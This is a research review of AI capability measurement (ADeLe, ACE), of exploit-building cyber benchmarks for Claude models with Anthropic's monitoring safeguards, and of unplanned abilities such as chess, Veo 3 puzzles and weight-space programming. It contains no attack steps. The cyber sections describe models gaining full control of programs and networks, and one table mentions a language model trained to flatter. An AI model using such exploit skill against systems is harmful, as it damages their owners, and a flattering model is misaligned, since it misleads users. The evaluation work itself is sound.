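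The resulting ability profile describes the model rather than the mix of questions on the test. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If an examiner repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Burden, who co-wrote the paper, wanted this property when he argued for measuring the largest maze a system can reliably solve. The profile also has an advantage over factor analysis because it doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested.

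### How accurate are the predictions?

Zhou and colleagues tested ADeLe on 15 models: six from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and o1, five from the Llama family, and four smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They compared it with two other predictors that learned from the text of the questions. One was a fine-tuned Llama model, and the other used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings).

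The table reports prediction accuracy as AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that a model got right than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

| New questions from | ADeLe | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
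|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings were better than the fine-tuned model at separating successes from failures on unfamiliar tasks, but not on familiar ones. ADeLe's predicted probabilities were also closer to the models' actual success rates. On benchmarks left out of training, they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. These more accurate probabilities may be the more useful improvement for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a job.

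The averages don't show how much the results differed between models. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but it fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the collection has too few very hard questions. If they are right, adding harder questions should help, but examiners would have to keep adding them as models improve. Models newer than o1 could easily have the same problem.

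*Nature* published the final version on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft, whose researchers worked on the project, reports in its summary, *ADeLe*, about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 preprint reports an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, but AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions, and this figure comes from familiar tasks. Any accuracy figure also needs a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

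### Does ADeLe decompose capability or difficulty?

Some evidence suggests that ADeLe's 18 scales are mainly a good description of what makes questions hard, rather than the complete list of basic abilities that the counting argument seemed to rule out.

Zhou and colleagues got almost the same results with only six of their 18 ratings. AUROC was 0.811 on familiar tasks and 0.742 on new benchmarks. They also tried using only three ratings that don't measure abilities: how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess. Together these gave an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. A model may fail a long question because it has more chances to make a mistake, even if every step is easy.

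The models' profiles differed in shape as well as in overall level, so they measure more than difficulty. Larger models did better mainly on the knowledge scales, while models trained to reason at length did better on logical and quantitative reasoning. The reasoning models also did better at understanding other minds, which Zhou and colleagues found surprising. This might be an unplanned benefit of training on subjects such as mathematics and programming, but the result comes from only about 300 questions, and the models differed in other ways too.

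It is also unclear how abilities combine. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure, because the model falls two levels short on the second scale. They also tried a simple formula that turns each gap between ability a and demand d into a probability, σ(a − d), and averages the results. Leaving out the rating for guessing, the four probabilities are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. The possible predictions are then:

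- 12%, if the weakest ability decides the outcome;
- 52%, with the geometric mean, which multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root;
- 67%, with the ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for the weakness.

The best of the three averages tested was one between the geometric mean and the ordinary average. It had an AUROC of 0.757 on the full collection, compared with 0.839 for the trained program. So even predictions based on a model's whole ability profile need to account for how its strengths and weaknesses interact, which may differ between tasks.

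The scales may not be comparable. A level 4 question in logic should be about as hard for people as a level 4 question in social understanding, but whether it is depends on how well GPT-4o applied the instructions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to make the scales comparable by estimating what share of the world's population could answer each question, then converting those shares into common levels of difficulty.

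ADeLe is stronger evidence for measurability than for the other two claims. It can place new kinds of written questions on its scales, which an ordinary benchmark can't do, but somebody still has to think of the questions. The first version also leaves out images and robotics, and has few tasks in which a model acts over many steps. On separability, the researchers compared existing models but didn't train one ability to see whether the others changed.

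### Having a model write the tests

Another approach is to let an AI model propose the abilities. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) describe ACE, a system they built at the Vector Institute in Toronto. They had a "scientist" model, OpenAI's o4-mini, divide mathematics into ten areas and 78 narrower capabilities, such as hypothesis testing and solving differential equations. The model then wrote problems for each capability, solved them and checked the solutions, which produced 8,529 tasks, or about 109 per capability.

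Testing every capability would be expensive in a larger subject, so ACE tries to predict some capabilities' scores from those of others. A program turns each capability's description into a point on a map, placing similar descriptions close together. The researchers assume that scores change smoothly across the map. They use a statistical method called a Gaussian process to estimate the score at each untested point and how uncertain that estimate is. One version of the system then tests the capability with the most uncertain estimate, adds the result to its data, and repeats the process.

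A simplified case shows how this works. If the system has tested one capability, a common version of the method gives the uncertainty about another as

variance = 1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²),

where d is the distance between them on the map and ℓ is how far a test's influence extends. This ignores noise and sets the variance to 1 before any testing. At a distance of half of ℓ, the variance is 0.22. At twice ℓ it is 0.98, so the system tests the more distant capability next.

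The formula doesn't include the score from the first test, so a surprisingly high result doesn't lead the system to test nearby capabilities more closely, except indirectly if it changes the estimate of ℓ. The system is good at covering a map evenly, but it doesn't really search for surprising results. If a model were excellent at one capability and poor at everything near it, the system could easily predict a low score for that capability and never test it. Afkanpour and colleagues mention a different selection rule for finding a model's strengths, but it would still rely on the map.

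### What the generated tests found

The most useful results came from running all the tests. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most consistently strong of the five models in the main comparison. o3-mini did slightly better in subjects such as geometry and statistics, while Claude did better in linear algebra, differential equations and numerical analysis. These differences wouldn't show in a single mathematics score, and they could matter to an engineer choosing between the two. But all of these subjects appear in ordinary university courses, so the study didn't find an ability that nobody would have listed.

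Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) studied models that invent their own tasks. Afkanpour and colleagues cite this work and say that such methods can reveal failures and interesting abilities that a fixed benchmark might miss. Many other automated methods start from an existing benchmark or look for a particular kind of problem, such as gaps in a model's knowledge, so they are less likely to find something nobody had in mind.

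ACE's tasks were mostly sound. Afkanpour and colleagues checked 180 by hand and found eight with wrong solutions, seven of which the automatic check had already caught. The check had also rejected 14 correct solutions. The bigger weakness was that many tasks for the same capability were very similar, so a high score on them is weak evidence of that capability.

ACE also has a ceiling on what it can detect. o4-mini wrote the problems, solved them and checked the solutions, and the system discarded problems it judged unsolved or wrongly solved. The test therefore contained almost nothing that o4-mini couldn't do. A stronger model could score close to 100%, and its score would give little information about what else it could do. Afkanpour and colleagues suggest using several different models to write and check tasks. This should reduce the effect of any one model's errors and blind spots, but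 the ceiling would remain if the tested model were better than all of them.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to test, because most of its problems have one right answer that a program can check. Generating reliable tests of persuasion, or of running a long project, would be much harder. The list of 78 capabilities stayed fixed during the experiment, although the researchers hope to let later versions add new ones while they run.

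### Fixed lists of dangerous abilities

Developers' safety frameworks rely on short lists of areas where a model could do serious harm. An automated system like ACE could make those lists more detailed, for example by dividing cyberattacks into hundreds of skills. One like ADeLe could estimate whether a model is close to succeeding at a task before anybody runs the full test. Neither is accurate enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and ACE still needs a person to name the area first.

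AI companies have changed which risks they track. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In its April 2025 revision, the company stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate category. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, by contrast, had no persuasion category when it began in 2024, and the company added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

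Google DeepMind made its addition after a model had shown at least some of the ability. In August 2024, OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, based on tests of the model's writing. But OpenAI had foreseen this ability, since it put persuasion on its own list before releasing GPT-4o. The two companies mainly disagreed about whether persuasion was dangerous enough to list, and better forecasts of test scores wouldn't have settled that.

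## Cyber skill in Claude models: targeted training or general improvement?

OpenAI's list of dangerous abilities already included cyberattacks in 2023, so the possibility that an AI model might be good at them was known. The dispute over Anthropic's Claude models is about how they gained this skill, and whether Anthropic could have made them better at programming without also making them better at breaking into software.

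Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and says it didn't explicitly train the model to have its cyber skill. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7, after experimenting with ways to reduce that model's cyber skill during training. In July it released Claude Opus 5 and said it hadn't deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks.

The models differ in many ways besides their cyber training, so this sequence isn't an experiment. But Anthropic has stated its aim for each model and published scores on some of the same tests, so readers can compare its claims with the results.

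### The claim about Mythos Preview

To break into software, an attacker usually has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the test. They also tested the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 1 in roughly 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100 and level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached levels 1 and 2 595 times in total, and in ten cases it reached level 5, which means full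 control of the program.

Carlini and colleagues attribute these results to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview does report large gains in software engineering, reasoning, computer use and office work, by the company's own measures. It is uncertain whether gains like these were enough to produce the cyber skill.

Mythos Preview found some previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. This is a good answer to the worry about memorised test questions, but it doesn't show how the model learned to find flaws. A model could practise on thousands of known flaws and then find new ones.

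### The case for targeted training

The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview directly on cyber tasks. This is a conjecture based on the pattern of scores and how practical such training would be, not on inside information.

The practical part of the argument is strong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs many varied problems and a program to check the answers. Open-source software supplies the problems, and checking whether an attack has worked is far easier than devising one. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them without false alarms, and the same tool could provide a reward during training. Anthropic already had the isolated computer environments that coding practice requires, as well as cyber tests from its safety work that its staff could have adapted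 for training.

The other part of the argument is that larger models usually improve a little at everything, while a steep improvement in one subject usually follows training in that subject. Models improved quickly at competition mathematics and agentic programming once developers trained them for those tasks. By this reasoning, a jump from two exploits to 181 probably came from training in building exploits.

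This inference is weaker than it looks, because an exploit can fail at any of its steps. If an exploit takes 20 independent steps and a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 97%, its chance of completing the exploit rises from about 1% to 54%. A broad improvement in careful programming could therefore cause a sudden rise in working exploits. But a rise from 80% to 97% is itself large, so this example shows only that a sudden rise is compatible with either targeted training or general improvement.

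Anthropic's wording is also consistent with both explanations, because it describes the company's aims and not the contents of the training data. Practice fixing security flaws, for example, could count as ordinary programming practice or as cyber training.

### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the jump from public evidence. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

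Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from a few that were still hard enough to separate the best models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report Mythos Preview's results on two of these in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, it built 157 working exploits that used the intended flaw, while Opus 4.6 built 15. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, it gained full control in 21 cases. No other model did so with the standard software. All five researchers also worked on the April report. Anthropic ran the Claude tests, but ExploitBench's creators verified the results on their benchmark.

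It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model, reports of serious flaws across 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so these organisations were probably searching much harder than before. A careful comparison would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and programs to search.

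Epoch AI also found evidence that earlier models were already good at this. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned. The earlier tools may have been just as good, or curl may have had few flaws left to find.

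So the jump that needs explaining is mainly in exploitation. Even there, some of the seven months may reflect general improvement, because Mythos Preview was also above Anthropic's trend for general capability. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi attributes this largely to size, since Mythos Preview is larger than the company's Opus models. He also reports a calculation by Ramez Naam, another writer on AI, that Mythos Preview broke the trend only among Claude models, which went from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead. But thezvi thinks it is right to compare Claude models with each other, because they tend to have the same weaknesses.

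### An ability that the first tests missed

Mythos Preview's results also depended on which version was tested. According to Epoch AI, some benchmark results came from an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger.

The AI Security Institute's tests include cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to work its way through. In May, the institute reported that a newer checkpoint had completed a range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities. But Epoch AI identifies this checkpoint as the April version,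 which Anthropic's partners had been using for about a month when the results came out, so the model already had these capabilities before the institute reported them.

### Trying to hold cyber skill down

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, which presumably means lowering them relative to its other abilities. Some press reports made this sound more definite. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, wrote that Anthropic claimed to have used new techniques to reduce the skill, but the company had said only that it tried.

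Opus 4.7 improved in other abilities, but its cyber skill hardly changed. Bathgate reports gains in advanced software engineering, and The Decoder, a news site, reports that accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% for Opus 4.6 to 80.6% for Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi summarises the model's system card as showing cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's launch figures, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview.

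If better programming normally brings better cyber skill, Opus 4.7 should have improved on CyberGym, and the flat score suggests that Anthropic's efforts cancelled the gain. That would be evidence that cyber skill can be partly separated from programming skill in a large commercial model. But CyberGym may not depend much on the kinds of programming that improved. The training may also have made Opus 4.7 less inclined to persist with cyber tasks without making it less able to do them. In that case, a different prompt or some fine-tuning might bring the skill back, as often happens after unlearning.

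One result suggests that any reduction was uneven. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited one particular contract, so Opus 4.7 apparently did something that Opus 4.6 couldn't. But this evidence comes from only one contract, with eight attempts per model. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy that had the same training without the attempted reduction would be much more informative.

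### Opus 5: a rise without deliberate cyber training

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 at the end of May and reported that it didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The company then released Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that the model's cyber skill "likely" comes from general improvement.

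This is clearer than the April statement because it covers the tasks the model trained on as well as the skills it ended up with. But "did not deliberately train" doesn't rule out incidental training. Anthropic doesn't claim to have removed security material from the model's data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, so Opus 5 could have encountered plenty of it in ordinary code.

The table shows results from the Opus 5 card, with safeguards switched off. OSS-Fuzz is a newer version of the crash test from April, with about 830 entry points. The Firefox test has 250 attempts. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests multi-stage operations.

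| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: average stages reached, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

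Opus 5 improved greatly on Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's description of Opus 5's training is accurate, a model can get much better at building exploits without deliberate practice at it, which removes the main reason for suspecting such practice in Mythos Preview. The ExploitBench results are also consistent with small gains at each stage multiplying across a long exploit. The average number of stages reached less than doubled, while the number of full exploits rose from 2 to 99.

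The comparison with Opus 4.8 may be flawed, though. If Anthropic tried to suppress cyber skill in Opus 4.8, as it did in Opus 4.7, then Opus 4.8 was an artificially weak starting point, and some of the rise could come from dropping those attempts.

### Equal general ability, unequal exploits

The comparison with Mythos 5, however, suggests that general ability does not determine cyber skill. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. The two models also found flaws in almost the same share of OSS-Fuzz targets, but Mythos 5 was clearly better at exploiting those flaws.

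The OSS-Fuzz counts alone wouldn't establish this. If the models were equally good at full exploits, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. The Firefox result is much stronger evidence, since Mythos 5 produced 221 full exploits and Opus 5 produced 131. Among attempts that achieved at least partial success, 98% of Mythos 5's reached a full exploit, compared with 60% of Opus 5's and 13% of Opus 4.8's.

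Anthropic treats the Firefox scores as further evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. But the test gives the model a set of crashes to start from, so partial success mostly shows that it can begin an exploit. OSS-Fuzz is the only test in the table that separately measures unguided searching, so the claim that the two models are similarly good at finding flaws rests mainly on that one internal test.

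The gap in exploitation also varied between tests. Opus 5 built 75% as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, 59% as many on Firefox and 31% as many on OSS-Fuzz. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, points out that on ExploitGym, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours but fell behind when each had six. Mythos 5 may make better use of long attempts, which could be a general ability that the index doesn't weigh heavily.

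On the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, Opus 5 did about as well overall as the Mythos models. The institute tested early checkpoints, and Anthropic reprints its findings in full. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. It didn't complete the Cooling Tower range.

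The ranges mostly test whether a model can link together common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. They have no active defenders, and the model starts with a goal and access to the network. The institute therefore concludes only that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside them.

### What else differed between the models

We would expect the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 if Mythos 5 had practised building exploits and Opus 5 hadn't. We might also expect it if Mythos 5 is the larger model, just as Mythos Preview was larger than earlier Opus models. A larger model could be more reliable over many difficult steps even when its average score on ordinary benchmarks is no higher. The general scores also aren't perfectly comparable, since Anthropic based one on 40 benchmarks and the other on 67.

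Programming practice is also hard to separate from cyber practice. A model that learns to repair crashes has to work out what caused them, and some of those causes are security flaws. Anthropic could truthfully say that it had set no cybersecurity tasks even if it had given the model thousands of problems that need much the same skills. Earlier experiments suggest that skills transfer more easily between closely related tasks than between distant ones, though results from the agents that Liu and colleagues trained suggest that apparent similarity can be misleading.

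Synthetic data could also have passed on cyber skill. Anthropic says it trained both Mythos Preview and Opus 5 partly on data generated by other models, but doesn't say which models or what the data covered. Yue and colleagues found that a model can learn to solve new problems by imitating a stronger one. If Mythos Preview wrote some of the programming examples for Opus 5, Opus 5 might have learned some of Mythos Preview's hacking skill from them without training on any task labelled "cybersecurity".

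Nearly all the evidence about training comes from Anthropic. The company has some reason to present cyber skill as an unavoidable result of progress, since that makes the skill look less like a choice. It also has reasons to be accurate, including legal duties and the risk that staff would contradict a false statement. Outside tests by the AI Security Institute can confirm that a model has a skill, but they can't show how the model acquired it.

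A matched experiment could settle much of this. A developer would take one pretrained model, make three copies and give them equal amounts of further training:

- The cyber copy practises programming and cyber tasks.
- The control copy practises programming and unrelated tasks, such as office work.
- The filtered copy gets the same training as the control copy, except that harmless programming problems replace any that resemble security work.

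If the control copy ended up about as good at exploits as the cyber copy, general improvement would be enough to explain the skill. If the control copy did better than the filtered copy, some of that improvement would have come from cyber practice in training that wasn't labelled as cyber. The developer would need to test finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them separately, since the Opus 5 results suggest that training can affect the two skills differently.

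### Can cyber skill be listed and separated?

These models provide little evidence against the idea that broad abilities can be listed. Cyber skill was on developers' lists, and Anthropic tested for it before release. But a list with a single entry for cyber skill would have missed the most important difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. More detailed lists can work quite well. ExploitBench, for example, divides building an exploit into 16 stages that a program can check, and those stages show progress that a count of full exploits would miss.

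The tests were a bigger problem than the list. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues say that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure its skill at building exploits. By July, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. A developer could list the right ability and still underestimate a new model's skill by months of progress.

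The evidence is mixed on whether cyber skill can be separated from programming skill. Results from Opus 5 suggest that cyber skill rises along with programming even when the developer isn't trying to raise it. Results from Opus 4.7 suggest that a developer may be able to hold some of it back, at least for one release and on some tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have similar general scores but very different success with exploits, so exploitation must depend on something besides general ability. None of this shows that a developer could make a model as good at programming as Opus 5 without also giving it considerable cyber skill.

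For Opus 5, Anthropic relied on restricting use. A monitoring system looks for risky requests, and a second model helps decide whether to block them. Ordinary users can ask Opus 5 to find flaws in source code, which helps programmers repair their own work. The safeguards are meant to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code outsiders usually don't have. Approved security professionals can apply to have some blocks removed, which works only because the underlying model still has the skill.

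## Other unplanned abilities reported in released models

Anthropic stated its aims for each Claude model, but people who report a surprising ability in somebody else's model can usually see only what the model does, not what its developer trained it on.

### Chess in GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text rather than holding a conversation. Users soon found that if they typed in the moves of a chess game, it would supply a good next move. Grant Slatton, a programmer, put its strength at about 1,800 Elo, roughly the level of a good club player. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist, played it against chess engines and estimated 1,750, though it made an illegal move in 16% of games. OpenAI's chat models played worse, even GPT-4, which was better at most other things.

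The model's chess skill more likely came from games that someone at OpenAI had selected by quality than from an accident of learning from the web. It had looked accidental because OpenAI had presented the model as a general text tool and hadn't mentioned chess. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper published that December by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, used chess puzzles to study something else. An appendix says that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written out as lists of moves, and only games between players rated 1,800 or higher.

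The statement covers GPT-4 and doesn't mention GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two models may well have shared data, since OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct six months after GPT-4, but this is an inference. The match between the 1,800 cut-off and the later model's rating adds little evidence of shared data, because a model can become stronger than the players it learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. They think it averaged out the players' individual mistakes.

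Later experiments showed that a model can learn chess from game records alone. Adam Karvonen trained a model with only 50 million parameters on 5 million games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it reached about 1,300 Elo in a day. He could also read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity with about 99% accuracy, so the model was doing more than looking up old games.

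In 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight found that many newer models lost almost every game against a chess engine on its lowest setting, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct kept winning. But GPT-4o played much better after Dynomight gave it a few examples and had it repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one, so the chat format had apparently kept it from using some of its skill.

Chess therefore no longer looks like a good example of an unplanned ability. The surprise was mostly that outsiders didn't know about the data.

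### Visual puzzles in Veo 3

Veo 3 is a Google model that makes short videos from a text prompt and an optional starting image. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on other kinds of task. For example, they gave it a picture of a maze and asked for a video of a marker moving along the open path to the goal. They tried 62 kinds of task informally, usually 12 times each, and measured its performance on seven with more care.

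Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes (5 × 5) in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, the previous version. By the same measure, Veo 3 scored 93% at picking out all the animals in a picture. When it traced the edges of objects in photographs, its best frame from ten attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system.

Allowing ten attempts per maze makes a high score easier to reach. If every maze were equally hard, a model that succeeded on one attempt in seven would score nearly 80%. That success rate is some way short of the reliable success that Harding and Sharadin require for a capability.

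The failures were also quite specific. In puzzles that required applying the same change to a new object, Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size fairly well but did worse than chance on reflections and rotations. It also failed at estimating depth, finding words in a grid of letters and folding laundry realistically. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested it on 12 kinds of reasoning in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* and concluded that it wasn't yet reliable at reasoning on its own.

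"Zero-shot" means that nobody fine-tuned the model for these tasks or gave it worked examples. Veo 3's training data may still have included similar tasks, since the web has plenty of animated maze solutions and image-editing tutorials, but Google hasn't published the training videos. The service also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, which might have solved some of the puzzles before the video model started. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this for several tasks, including mazes, and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve them from the image alone.

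Google probably didn't build a video generator to trace edges or solve mazes, so these abilities still look unplanned, in the sense that Google wasn't aiming for them. Nobody outside Google can say whether the training data included examples of these tasks.

### OpenAI's olympiad result

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Its score of 35 out of 42 would have earned a gold medal. The model worked under the same time limits as the contestants, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded the proofs.

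Alexander Wei, who led the work, said the result came from general-purpose reinforcement learning and using more computation while answering, rather than from a narrow method built for the task. OpenAI published the proofs but not the model's size, its training problems or the amount of computation used for each answer.

A general method can still use specialised data. Google DeepMind announced the same score that month with a version of Gemini, and said it had given the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and general tips on olympiad questions. It is unclear from OpenAI's statement whether its model had something similar.

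In August, OpenAI reported a gold-medal score at the equivalent programming contest, using a group of models that it said it hadn't trained specifically for that event. This makes the claim of generality more believable. But OpenAI had been trying to improve its models' mathematics and programming for years, so the ability was planned, even though the speed of the improvement surprised many people.

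### Reading and writing a network's weights

People can rarely learn much from reading a network's weights (its parameters). On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks did from their weights, repair faulty networks and write new ones, all without training the networks in the usual way.

In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objected that the experiments used quite different techniques. The table follows his summary of the main ones.

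| What Astra did | Weights in the network | Help it had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the game a network played | 17,000 | None | 4 of 4 correct |
| Named the shape a network drew | 24,000 | None | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repaired a network that drove a car | 172,000 | A recording of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Wrote networks to play three games | 20,000 | The games' rules and code | Beat a long-trained network on one game |
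| Wrote a network to play Go | 1.5 million | Python; up to 50 batches of test games | Beat trained networks |
| Picked out a language model trained to flatter | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| Improved Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Python; 50 batches of practice problems | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Tried the same with Gemma 3 | 270 million | Python; 50 batches of practice problems | Failed |

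Astra worked without tools only on very small networks. For its most publicised result, the improvement in Qwen, it wrote programs and ran the model, as a human engineer would.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day check of the claims by a team at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The team asked Astra to write new networks to play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original report. To rule out the possibility that Astra was reproducing memorised networks, the team made mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. A network written for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on these versions, but networks Astra wrote specifically for them averaged 515.

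Astra seems to have planned a strategy and then translated it into numbers. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose each input is 1 if the ball or paddle is in a certain column and 0 otherwise. Give the ball's input for column c a weight of 1,000c, give the paddle's a weight of −1,000c, and subtract 500. The total is

1,000 × (ball's column − paddle's column) − 500.

When the ball is in column 7 and the paddle is in column 4, this value is 2,500, which switches on a unit that moves the paddle right. When both are in the same column, the value is −500 and the unit stays off. Astra's actual network predicted where the ball would land and used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Two AI models turned it back into Python programs that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested.

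The method works much less well when the program would be hard to write. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 49.6% of the time, while simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%.

Astra's ability to read networks was narrower too. In the original game networks, each input corresponded to a labelled type of object in a known cell, so the first layer was almost a map of the board. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, and Astra recovered the layouts but mostly missed the rules. For example, it found all nine holes in a game of Whac-A-Mole but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

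Claude Opus 5.5 often fell back on familiar answers. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, showed it parts of three small language models trained on Python, romanized Japanese and English, and it answered "English" in all 15 runs. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave it a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, and it described the images as animal photos. In another test, Ahmed changed the order of a network's outputs. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but every pair of class names it interpreted was wrong, apparently because it remembered the usual order.

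### Was it a side effect or something Astra had learned?

According to the Hindustan Times, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, thinks Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had been trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

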